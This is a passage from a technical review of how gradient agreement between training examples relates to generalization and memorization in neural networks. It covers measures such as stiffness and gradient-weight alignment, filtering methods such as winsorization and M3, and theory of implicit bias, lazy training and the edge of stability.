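| Cosine stiffness | average of gᵢ·gⱼ / (\|gᵢ\|\|gⱼ\|), for i ≠ j | 1/2 | 0 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of one weight | (mean of its gradient)² / variance of its gradient | infinite for the shared weight, 1/3 for private ones | undefined for the shared weight, 1/3 for private ones |
| Gradient diversity | 1/α | 8/5 | 4 |
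| Gradient confusion | smallest ζ ≥ 0 such that gᵢ·gⱼ ≥ −ζ for all i ≠ j | 0 | 0 |

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) studied how a small step on one example changes the loss on another. They used small fully connected and convolutional networks on four image data sets, and compared about 500 images at a time, or about 3,000 when there were 100 classes. At first, a step on one image lowered the loss only on other images of the same class. Steps then increasingly helped images of other classes too, but once the network began to overfit, the effects within and between classes both fell towards zero. The pattern was much the same for pairs of training images, pairs of validation images and mixed pairs. The mixed pairs are the most relevant to generalization, because they measure whether progress on training data carries over to unseen data.

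Stiffness also reflected the meaning of the images. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into groups of five related classes. A network trained only on the 100 class labels still showed more stiffness within these groups than between unrelated classes.

The cosine gives every pair of examples the same weight, so an example that the network has almost fitted counts as much as one that still has a large gradient. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the sample size. α needs only two running sums, so Chatterjee and Zielinski could use samples about a hundred times larger.

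**Gradient signal-to-noise ratio.** Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, measured agreement separately for each parameter. For a single parameter the ratio r equals α/(1 − α), so it contains the same information on a different scale. They linked it to generalization through the expected fall in test loss in one step, divided by the expected fall in training loss:

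R = 1 − (1/n) · Σⱼ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n)

Here n is the number of training examples and Wⱼ is parameter j's share of the fall in training loss. In terms of α over the whole data distribution, the formula becomes R = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α). In the real six-feature set, this α is 1/2 and n is 4, so R is 0.8. Calculating R directly from the gradients gives the same value, because in the first step the average training loss falls in proportion to |g|² = 5/4 and the held-out loss in proportion to 1. In the random set, R is zero.

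The derivation assumes that average gradients on training and test data have the same distribution, which is plausible only early in training. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, eight network widths and up to 50 percent random labels. Predicted and measured values of R nearly matched early in training. They later diverged but were still highly correlated at epoch 2,500. The formula is least accurate once the network has started to overfit, which is when an explanation is most needed.

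On CIFAR images, the average ratio rose early and stayed high with true labels but stayed low with random labels. The increase in agreement was modest. For an average parameter, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign rose from about 50 to 56 percent. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that, by contrast, they saw coherence rise on random data too. One possible reason for the difference is that a plain average weights all parameters equally, while α gives more weight to those with large gradients.

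Liu and colleagues also ran a control that suggests better features made the gradients agree more. They trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to multiply two numbers, using 200 examples. The signal-to-noise ratio in the second layer rose when the first layer could learn, but fell and stayed low when they froze the first layer at its random starting weights. They list the correlation with the right answer for five neurons, and for four of them it rose from between −0.33 and 0.11 to at least 0.40.

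*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) calls research on this ratio "relatively underexplored". It lists later work that uses the ratio as a practical heuristic, for example to choose network architectures.

Yin and colleagues (2018) introduced gradient diversity to study how large a batch can be before further increases stop saving training time. High diversity favors large batches because different examples then contribute different information. According to Chatterjee and Zielinski, Yin and colleagues never measured gradient diversity in their experiments. The measure is also impractical in one case, because it becomes infinite when the average gradient is zero and the individual gradients are not.

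Sankararaman and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called gradient confusion, which depends only on the pair of examples whose gradients conflict most. They used it to study how fast SGD converges, and did not study generalization. It can't separate memorization from generalization in the six-feature example, because perpendicular gradients don't conflict. In a large data set, one mislabeled image might determine the measure's value.

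### Gradient-weight alignment

A more recent measure avoids comparing examples with each other. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, compare each example's gradient with the network's current weights w:

γᵢ = cosine of the angle between −gᵢ and w

The score is high if a step on example i would push the weights further in the direction they already point. The measure for the whole training set is the average score divided by (excess kurtosis + 1.2). Excess kurtosis is large if a few examples have extreme scores.

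This can substitute for coherence because weights are largely the sum of past updates. In the six-feature example, where all weights start at zero and the average gradient never changes direction, the average γ is exactly √α, which is 0.79 on the real set and 0.5 on the random one. The relationship must be less exact in a deep network that starts from random weights.

Hölzl and colleagues use only the last layer, whose gradient has a short formula, and collect the scores batch by batch over an epoch. For a vision transformer (an image network) on ImageNet, this added about 2.5 seconds per epoch on one graphics card and didn't increase peak memory. Checking a validation set of 1 percent of the data took 16 seconds. Pairwise comparisons require storing the gradients of all examples. Hölzl and colleagues argue that earlier coherence measures are impractical for this reason, but α doesn't require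 it.

They tested the measure as a form of early stopping, keeping the version of the network at which the measure peaked. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for this method and for the usual one, which uses a held-out validation set. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

| Network and data | 10% validation set | 1% validation set | Gradient-weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
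| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| Transformer, 9% wrong labels | 78.31 | 78.70 | 78.93 |
| Transformer, 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, 9% wrong labels | 85.33 | 86.05 | 86.08 |
| ConvNeXt, 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

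Using gradient alignment to decide when to stop training beat using the larger validation set in seven of eight cases and the smaller set in four. The margins were mostly below one point, and the best and worst of three runs often differed by more than that. The alignment runs could also train on all the data, which may account for part of the advantage. Gradient disparity, a measure based on the distances between gradients, did much worse as a stopping rule. It averaged 67.22 percent for the transformer on ImageNet, with a spread of more than 13 points between runs.

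Across both architectures and several levels of label noise on CIFAR-10, the highest average alignment during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy, though the noise itself could lower both. In fine-tuning, where training continues from an already trained network, alignment started high, dipped and then rose, so Hölzl and colleagues had to change their stopping rule to look for the peak after the dip. They tested only image classification, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other tasks.

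### Low test error without broad agreement

*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that simulate fluid flow by repeatedly predicting the next state from the current one. ("Autoregressive" often refers to language models, but these networks work on grids of physical quantities.) The equations of motion are the same at every moment, so if a network has learned them, a gradient step on an early state should also improve its predictions from a late one.

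They trained two kinds of network, with about 13 million and 5 million parameters, three times each. The data were two-dimensional flows from three classes of starting conditions, with 6,500 simulations per class and 16 time steps from each simulation. They then measured how a training step on one held-out state would affect the error on another. The effect shrank rapidly as the time between the two states increased, and there was almost none between states from different classes. A second set of flows, with viscosity, gave similar results. Yet the networks had low error on single-step predictions for unseen flows.

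Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between nearby states and have not learned a general law. If so, good test performance requires gradients to agree only among similar examples, which would fit the low values of α on ImageNet. But the pattern may come partly from the measure, which corrects for overlap between gradients. A batch has about 3.1 million output values, fewer than the number of parameters in either network, so without regularization such a correction could make every state look independent of the others, whatever the network had learned.

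### Why some examples are learned early

If agreement speeds up learning, examples that share more with the rest should be learned first. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that after one epoch, networks starting from different random weights get many of the same examples right and many of the same ones wrong. They suggested that the easy examples contain simple patterns. But in Chatterjee and Zielinski's single-image test, networks learned easy images no faster than hard ones.

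To test whether easy images instead have more in common, Chatterjee and Zielinski used the eight ResNet-50 runs behind that test to build two sets of 550,000 images each. The easy set contained images that the network had usually classified correctly, and the hard set contained images that it had usually got wrong. They held out 50,000 images from each set. A new ResNet-50 had higher coherence and a smaller generalization gap on the easy set than on the hard set. In another run, they gave half of all ImageNet images random labels. The correctly labeled images had higher coherence, and the network learned them much faster.

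They also used the two sets to test a rival explanation, that gradient descent learns simple functions before complicated ones. If so, easy images might be those far from the boundary between classes, and a network trained on the hard images near the boundary should classify the easy ones well. But a network trained on the hard set got only 17 percent of the held-out easy images right, compared with 71 percent for one trained on the easy set. This counts against this version of the explanation, though the hard set may contain more ambiguous or mislabeled images, which would make it a worse training set for any method.

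The link between coherence and early learning follows partly from the definitions. An example with a gradient close to the average benefits from most steps, so the network tends to learn it early. The easy set also had the smaller generalization gap, which is more informative, but the selection may have changed other things, such as the mix of classes or the number of bad labels.

### Correlation and cause

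Replacing photographs with noise while keeping the network and training settings the same shows that the data affect both coherence and generalization. Shared structure in the photographs could cause both separately, so the experiment doesn't show that coherence produces generalization. The same limitation applies to comparisons between levels of label noise and between easy and hard images.

Varying something other than the data helps somewhat. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite work by Mehta and colleagues (2021), who changed the scale of the starting weights and found that, within a class, a measure very similar to α tracked how well the network generalized. But different starting weights can also lead to different features, and the frozen-layer control by Liu and colleagues suggests that better features increase agreement. Useful features could therefore explain some of the correlation by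 making gradients more coherent.

There is also evidence that agreement can change without much effect on accuracy. Fort and colleagues measured how far apart two images of the same class can be before a gradient step on one stops reducing the loss on the other. Higher learning rates shortened this distance, even at the same training loss, but the networks were about equally accurate.

Success at early stopping doesn't show that gradient agreement causes generalization either, because a good predictor needn't be a cause. A more direct test would keep the data, the network and its starting weights fixed, and change only how gradient descent combines the per-example gradients.

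## Does removing poorly shared gradients reduce memorization?

If widely shared gradient directions make a network generalize and poorly shared ones make it memorize, then blocking the poorly shared ones should shrink the generalization gap and make random data much harder to fit than real data. This test changes only how gradient descent combines the gradients, so any difference in the gap must come from the updates. Chatterjee prefers such interventions to statistics like stiffness, which describe training without changing it.

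Chatterjee took the idea from random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A tree can't memorize random labels if every leaf must hold some minimum number of examples. He looked for a similar restriction on gradient descent.

### Clipping the outliers

His method, winsorized gradient descent, limits how far a few unusual examples can move any one parameter. At each step, it does the following for every parameter separately:

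1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch with respect to that parameter.
2. Find the c-th and the (100 − c)-th percentiles of these values.
3. Raise any value below the lower percentile to that percentile, and reduce any value above the upper one in the same way.
4. Average the results and update the parameter as usual.

In a batch of 100, c = 2 clips the two highest and two lowest values. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary SGD, and setting it to 50 replaces the average with the median.

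In the six-feature example, using the median gradient prevents memorization completely. Each private feature produces a gradient on only one of the four training examples, so the median gradient for its weight is zero. On the real set, only the shared weight changes, and the model ends with no error on the training examples or the held-out one. On the random set, no weight changes, so the model learns nothing and has a loss of 0.5 on every example. The gap between training and test loss is zero only because both losses are equally high. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if test performance doesn't get worse.

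Chatterjee tested winsorization on MNIST. He used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each (about 335,000 parameters) and trained it for 100 epochs with values of c from 0 to 8. He randomized the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training images. Some random labels are correct by chance, so about 77.5 percent of labels are correct at 25 percent noise. He predicted that a larger c would reduce overfitting but also lower training accuracy, and that a small c would only slow overfitting, since it clips only the most extreme values.

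The results agreed with these predictions. When c was above 1, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, as one would expect if the network learned the correct labels and ignored the wrong ones. At c = 8 it stayed below that share, so the network also failed to learn some correct labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski add that clipping slowed learning much more on fully random labels than on the original ones.

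Overfitting is hard to measure here because the training labels are noisy and the test labels are not. A network that learned only the correct labels in a half-randomized training set would score about 55 percent on that set and perhaps 98 percent on the test set, so the gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) would be minus 43 points. Chatterjee corrected for this by calculating what the test accuracy would be if the test labels were equally noisy.

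Another of his measurements suggests why clipping affects wrong labels most. In a wider MNIST network trained without clipping, he estimated how much the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples each contributed to the fall in loss, using 400 per-example gradients and 600 of the weights. With 25 or 50 percent noise, the correct examples contributed more at first. After a few steps the network had fitted them, and the incorrect examples contributed more. This reversal did not occur when he shuffled which examples counted as correct. Most of the training run therefore goes into fitting wrong labels, whose gradients have little in common.

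Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes much more computation and memory than computing only the average gradient. With heavy clipping, accuracy on both training and test data also peaked and then fell. Chatterjee's partial explanation is that a clipped step no longer follows the gradient of the loss, so it can increase the loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski are unsure of the cause but suspect feedback between layers that keeps amplifying the strongest directions.

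The experiment also doesn't show that agreement between gradients is what matters, because other ways of restraining training have a similar effect. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training and never compares gradients. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that well-tuned dropout also makes noise harder to fit without hurting generalization on real data. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that dropout, weight decay and early stopping may all work by weakening poorly shared directions. That could be true, but if every successful regularizer counts as support for the theory, winsorization's success is weaker evidence than it first appears.

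### The median of three batches

Winsorization was too computationally demanding for ImageNet, and it doesn't work with batch normalization, which leaves no separate gradient for each example. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore used a less demanding method called M3, following preliminary work that Zielinski and colleagues published in 2020. M3 computes the average gradient of each of three small batches at the same weights, then updates each parameter using the median of its three values. The median of three numbers is their sum minus the largest and the smallest, so the method needs little extra memory.

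Suppose the three averages for a parameter are −9, 0 and 0. Ordinary SGD uses their mean, −3, while M3 uses 0 because only one batch has a nonzero average. If all three averages are −3, both methods use −3.

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with three batches of 256 images per update and a learning rate of 0.2. The control run used the mean of the same three batches and was otherwise identical. They did this on ImageNet, on a copy with half the training images replaced by Gaussian noise, and on a copy with all of them replaced. (These were noise images, not photographs with wrong labels.)

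| Training images | Mean: training accuracy | Mean: gap | M3: training accuracy | M3: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | about 100% | 47.15 points | almost 100% | 43.34 points |
| Half noise | about 100% | 77.13 points | just under 50% | 25.90 points |
| All noise | memorized | – | learned nothing | – |

The bottom row gives the clearest support for the theory. The same network, data and learning rate produced complete memorization with the mean and none with the median. In the half-noise run, the network learned only the photographs with M3, but learned both the photographs and the noise images with the mean. On the original data, M3 slowed training only slightly, and only after the network had learned about half of the images.

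M3 improved accuracy on new photographs by a few points at most. Subtracting the gaps from the training accuracies implies a test accuracy of about 53 percent for the mean and at most 57 percent for M3 on the original data, and about 23 percent for the mean and at most 24 percent for M3 in the half-noise runs. Nearly all of the 51-point reduction in the half-noise gap therefore came from not fitting the noise images. The network trained with M3 still fitted almost all of the photographs in its training set, so its gap for photographs alone was around 75 points.

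These experiments show that memorizing noise images depends on poorly shared updates, but not that such updates cause most of the generalization gap on real images. M3 may be too crude to remove the directions responsible, or much of that gap may have another source.

M3 also needs careful tuning. Larger batches make the three averages more alike, so the median removes less, while smaller batches make the batch normalization statistics unreliable. Training was unstable at some learning rates.

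### A rule for each parameter

The median and the clipping level are somewhat arbitrary choices. Litman and Guo instead derive a cutoff by asking whether a step computed from some examples would reduce the loss on another. Take a batch of b examples and set example a aside. A small step using only the other examples reduces the loss on a by about

η · gₐ · (average gradient of the other b − 1 examples)

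Example a had no influence on this step, so it can stand in for unseen data. If we set each example aside in turn and average the results, the expected improvement is

η · (average of gₐ · g_c over all pairs of different examples)

This is the agreement between different examples' gradients. The ordinary fall in training loss also includes the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, which is always positive and doesn't measure any effect on other data.

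A dot product is a sum over parameters, so we can consider one parameter at a time. Let its gradients on the b examples have mean μ and variance σ², where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The square of their sum is b²μ². It consists of the products of different examples plus the squares of the individual gradients, and those squares add up to b(σ² + μ²). Subtracting them and dividing by the b(b − 1) ordered pairs gives

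average agreement = [b²μ² − b(σ² + μ²)] / [b(b − 1)] = μ² − σ²/(b − 1)

Litman and Guo's rule is to update a parameter only if this is positive, in other words if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

This is the same as requiring α for that parameter to exceed 1/b, its value when the examples' gradients are orthogonal. So the average example must help at least one other example a little, as well as itself.

Here is how the rule treats three batches of four examples:

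| Gradients for one parameter | μ² | σ²/(b − 1) | Average agreement | Update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No, exactly at the cutoff |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| (5, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 11/6 | −5/6 | No |

The mean gradient is 1 in every row, so ordinary gradient descent would make the same update each time. In the first row, one example accounts for the whole gradient, and the product of any two different examples' gradients is zero. In the second, two examples agree. In the third, two examples conflict, so a step that helps one hurts the other.

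Litman and Guo's rule is more permissive than the median. In a batch of 100 where two examples have a gradient of 50 and the rest have zero, the median is zero, but the rule allows the update because μ² is 1 and σ²/(b − 1) is about 0.49.

In practice, Litman and Guo avoid computing per-example gradients by modifying Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. They add a third running average, of how far each batch gradient falls from the previous running mean. This average approximates σ²/(b − 1) if successive batches are similar and the weights change slowly. It requires storing one more number per parameter but no extra gradient computation. They also replace the on-off rule with a soft one that blocks an update below the cutoff and lets through a growing fraction of it above the cutoff.

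The derivation assumes that the current weights don't depend on the examples in the batch. That holds during the first pass through the data, but in later passes the network has already trained on the example we set aside, so leaving it out of one step doesn't make it equivalent to new data. Litman and Guo acknowledge this and bound the resulting error by how much a reused batch differs statistically from a fresh one, but that difference could be large.

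This is a serious limitation, because the rule is least needed when the assumption holds. With fresh examples, μ² − σ²/(b − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the square of the parameter's true average gradient, and a square can't be negative. A negative estimate therefore comes from sampling noise, and a small unfiltered step already reduces the population risk on average. Filtering may still help by making the steps less noisy. But memorization mostly comes from using the same examples repeatedly, which the derivation doesn't cover.

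### Three tests of the rule

The evidence for using the rule on repeated data is therefore mainly experimental. Litman and Guo compared the rule with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on three main tasks.

| Task and measure | Network | Seeds | AdamW | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation: iterations to reach a relative error of 0.40 | about 1.8 million parameters | 3 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
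| Modular division: steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy | two-layer transformer | not given | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Preference tuning: final accuracy | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 | 0.566 | 0.641 |

In the first task, a network learned to solve an equation for a wave that moves at constant speed, starting from noisy measurements of the wave's initial shape. Litman and Guo measured its error against the exact solution. The table shows AdamW at the best of the four learning rates they tried. The rule needed 2.4 times fewer iterations than AdamW and reached a lower minimum error, 0.249 compared with 0.309. Part of the advantage depended on a warm-up phase at the start of training. Without it, the rule needed 2,500 iterations, only 1.32 times fewer than AdamW.

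The second task, a standard example of grokking, was to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a quarter of the possible problems used for training. The rule shortened the delay by a factor of 4.9, the largest speed-up. There are only 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, so the training set had about 2,300 examples and the network must have seen them repeatedly, which violates the independence assumption. This suggests that the rule can work outside the conditions it was derived for, but also that the derivation can't fully explain why it works.

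In the third task, Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback data set, with one response in each pair labeled as preferred. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred response, and swapped the labels on 30 percent of the training pairs. Accuracy is the share of correctly labeled held-out pairs that the model ranked in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The filtered model stayed about three times closer to the original model, measured by the average change in its implied rewards.

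Both methods used the same hyperparameters here, so AdamW's learning rate may have been poor for such noisy data. The rule can only shrink an update or leave it unchanged, and smaller steps would also keep a model closer to its starting point. Testing AdamW at several lower learning rates would make the comparison fairer. Smaller steps are less likely to explain the result of the wave experiment, where AdamW got slower when Litman and Guo reduced its learning rate below the best value.

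Early stopping doesn't seem to explain all of the benefit either. Litman and Guo also trained networks to predict a chaotic system from noisy measurements. With AdamW, error on clean held-out data fell, then rose as the network fitted the noise. The filtered networks ended with a lower error than AdamW had at its best point, so stopping AdamW at that point would not have matched them.

These results are promising for an optimizer, but they are only indirect evidence about why ordinary networks generalize. The rule changes the size of the steps and the amount of noise in them, as well as which examples influence them. Most of the tasks also contain noise that Litman and Guo added independently to each example, which is the kind that a filter based on agreement should handle best. Ordinary gradient descent, moreover, generalizes without such a filter. A stronger test would be to shrink each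 update by the same total amount regardless of agreement, and check whether the benefit disappears.

### Rare patterns and shared mistakes

A gradient supported by few examples can come from a correct but rare pattern, such as an unusual breed of dog or an irregular verb, but all of these methods assume it is probably noise. Suppose a pattern occurs in one of every 10,000 examples and training uses batches of 100. About 1 percent of batches contain the pattern, and only about one in 200 of those contains it twice. So in nearly every batch where the pattern appears, only one example supports its gradient, as in the (4, 0, 0, 0) case. The gradient of a single wrong label looks the same, so Winsorization, the median and the single-batch version of Litman and Guo's rule would all suppress both.

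*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) describes randomly labeled examples as simply extremely difficult ones. Networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but learn the difficult ones more slowly. The paper concludes that, in real data, difficult examples contain more information than easy ones, and that memorizing them may improve generalization. Similarly, in Carbonnelle's experiment with clustered data, the network did better when the training set included more atypical examples.

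M3's results on ImageNet show that a filter doesn't have to reduce overall accuracy. But average accuracy over the test set can stay high even if accuracy on rare cases falls, so a better test would measure accuracy separately for common and rare patterns.

Larger batches would help, because a rare pattern would appear more than once in each. Litman and Guo also adapt their rule for repeated passes through n examples in batches of b, multiplying the variance estimate by b/(n − b). This version is meant to measure agreement across the whole training set instead of within one batch. For batches of 100 from 50,000 examples, the factor is about 0.002, so many more parameters pass the cutoff. This allows more updates from rare patterns, but also more noise.

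A filter that removes poorly shared gradients would also keep errors that many examples share. If annotators regularly label huskies as wolves, the wrong labels produce similar gradients, which reinforce each other. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that even randomly assigned wrong labels may have some coherence, and that this could explain why test accuracy falls as a network learns them.

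## How does training choose among solutions that fit the data equally well?

In the three-weight example, gradient descent ended at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), although the memorizing weights (1, 1, 0) also fit both training examples with zero loss. Since the loss is the same, the explanation has to lie in the path that training takes. Theorists have proved where that path ends for a few simple models.

### The shortest weights and the widest margin

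The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss. If gradient descent starts from zero, it converges to the fitting solution with the shortest weight vector. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the final weights are a linear combination of the training inputs. Any other fitting solution differs from these weights by a vector that leaves every training output unchanged. That vector is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and so also to the final weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding it makes the weights longer. Here the squared length is 2/3 for (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and 2 for (1, 1, 0).

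Training never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs, so it converges to the fitting solution nearest to where it started. If it started at (1, 1, 0), which already fits the data, it would stay there.

In the six-feature example, the squared length of the final weights is 0.8 on the real set and 4 on the random set. The real set allows a short solution because one weight, on the shared feature, reduces the error on all four examples. No single weight does this on the random set, and the shortest solution there memorizes the examples.

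Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or a generalization of it, where z is the model's score for the right answer. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the model classifies every example correctly. Only their direction affects the predicted class. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear models on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

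An example's gradient shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶻ, where z is its score. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with a score of 20, so the examples closest to the boundary eventually determine the updates. The starting point doesn't matter in the limit, because the weights grow until it is negligible by comparison.

The direction converges very slowly. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is proportional to 1/log t. Halving the error that remains after 1,000 steps therefore takes 1,000,000 steps in total. This may be why it can help to continue training long after a network has classified its whole training set correctly. Soudry and colleagues also note that other optimizers, such as Adam, have a different bias.

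If we treat the six-feature example as classification, the margin is about 1.12 on the real set and 0.5 on the random set. Gradient descent finds the widest margin in both cases, but on the random set that boundary is useless for new data. The theorem therefore describes which solution gradient descent finds, but doesn't guarantee that the solution generalizes.

The result also fits poorly with one part of the coherence theory. Chatterjee and Zielinski expect updates to become less stable once a few examples dominate the average gradient. Here a few examples increasingly dominate it, yet their influence widens the margin.

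### Layers that line up

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. It can only compute linear functions, but its layers affect each other's gradients, as in ordinary deep networks. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that on separable data, each matrix approaches rank one when rescaled to a fixed size. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output. Each layer's output direction also aligns with the next layer's input direction. With the logistic loss, the network as a whole converges to the maximum-margin solution.

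The proof relies on a quantity that training with very small steps leaves unchanged. For neighboring layers Wₖ and Wₖ₊₁, it is

Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ

As the weights grow without limit, this fixed difference becomes negligible, and neighboring layers end up with nearly the same strengths along the same directions. The last layer has rank one because it has only one output, so the layers before it also become approximately rank one.

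Much of this does not carry over to ordinary networks. The theorem requires linearly separable data and, for gradient descent, steps that shrink as the weights grow. It describes the limit of endless training and gives no rate of convergence. Ji and Telgarsky ran a preliminary test on the last three layers of AlexNet, a nonlinear network, measuring how much of each weight matrix's size lies in its strongest direction. The values were well above the theoretical minimum, but a random matrix also exceeds that minimum, and the measurement doesn't show whether neighboring layers line up. Simon and colleagues list margin results for some nonlinear networks but see no unified theory of such networks yet.

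Chatterjee and Zielinski have a more basic objection to explanations based on small weights. Even if small weights explained good test performance, we would still need to know why training finds them on real data and not on random data.

### Lazy training and feature learning

In a linear model, the direction of each example's gradient depends only on the input, so it stays fixed during training. A deep network behaves in nearly the same way in the lazy regime, where its weights and hidden activations barely move from their random starting values, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another, stays nearly fixed. In the feature-learning regime, the activations and the kernel both change substantially.

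The scale of a network's output can determine which regime the network trains in. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights had to grow a lot, and they clustered around the three directions the smaller network uses. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

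Width has a similar effect. With the usual starting scale, a very wide network is lazy. Dividing the final layer's weights by the width instead of by its square root restores feature learning.

Lazy networks are convenient for theory because the minimum-norm result applies to them, except that training minimizes distance from the starting weights instead of length. But Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that we still have to explain why the fixed kernel suits real data and not random data. Chatterjee's idea that training "bootstraps" a useful similarity between examples doesn't apply to lazy networks, because the similarity between any two photographs stays the same throughout training. Linearized models also tend to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, according to Simon and colleagues, although they may describe the fine-tuning of language models fairly well.

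### How depth amplifies shared features

To show how depth could strengthen the selection of shared features, Chatterjee and Zielinski give each feature in the six-feature model two weights, u and w. The output is u₁w₁x₁ + … + u₆w₆x₆, and all weights start at 0.01. The gradient for u₆ is proportional to w₆, and the gradient for w₆ is proportional to u₆, so when one grows, the other grows faster.

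In the linear model, the shared weight stays four times as large as each private one, but in the deeper model this ratio increases during training. If the steps are small, the shared pair grows by a factor of about 100 before the model fits the data, while each private pair grows by the fourth root of that, about 3.2. The final products are about 0.999 for the shared feature and 0.001 for each private one, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the linear model. The deeper model therefore predicts the held-out example almost exactly.

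This depends on starting with small weights. If all weights start at 0.5, the same calculation gives products of about 0.68 and 0.32. The model fits the data before the weights grow much, so the feedback has little time to act.

The feedback can also overcome unfavorable initial weights. In the small network with two hidden neurons, Chatterjee and Zielinski started the memorizing neuron's output weight at 0.1 or 0.2 and the shared-feature neuron's at 0.01. The shared-feature neuron still overtook the memorizing one. When the initial gap was large enough, the shared-feature neuron never caught up, and the network generalized poorly.

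Deep linear networks show a similar pattern, learning the strongest components of a task first. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen this tendency.

Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that the same selection could explain why wider networks often generalize better. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so its most coherent one is likely to be more coherent than a narrow network's. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it. The explanation can't hold for every wide network, since a very wide one whose weights start at the usual scale is lazy, meaning its features hardly change during training.

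Nor does gradient descent always find a shared feature, even one that every example contains. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs each have two parts. One part is a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. The other is Gaussian noise of strength σ in d dimensions. They proved that ordinary gradient descent fits the training data through the noise if the ratio

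|μ| / (σ√d)

is below roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The training loss becomes as small as one likes, but the test error stays at 24 percent or more.

This threshold matches a rough coherence calculation. If the gradients overlap as much as the inputs do, the shared fraction of their squared length is about the square of the ratio. Under that assumption, a step on one example below the threshold helps that example more than it helps all the others combined. The coherence theory would therefore predict this failure, which shows that a shared direction must also be strong enough to outweigh the private ones.

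Huang and colleagues also proved that randomly flipping a small share of the labels at every step can solve the problem. The flips stop the memorized noise from growing beyond a certain level, while the signal keeps growing. The training loss stays high, but the test error falls almost to zero when d is much larger than n². In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, flipping labels worked better than ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the noise.

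### Large steps and the edge of stability

Many of these results assume very small steps. Larger steps add a bias of their own, which depends on the curvature of the loss.

For a loss of ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves x to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is above 200. For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

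*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there. The weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction without diverging, and the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. They don't yet know why the sharpness rises.

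The loss ½yx² shows what keeps the sharpness from rising further. Its curvature along x is y. When x is 0, the gradient for y is zero, so the curvature stays the same. When x swings between −0.2 and 0.2, the gradient for y is 0.02 at both ends, so every step reduces y. The swings therefore push the weights towards a flatter region, and they die down once the sharpness is below the limit.

Cohen and colleagues averaged over these swings to find the smoother path underneath. When the weights swing along one direction, that path follows

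dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ² · ∇S(w)]

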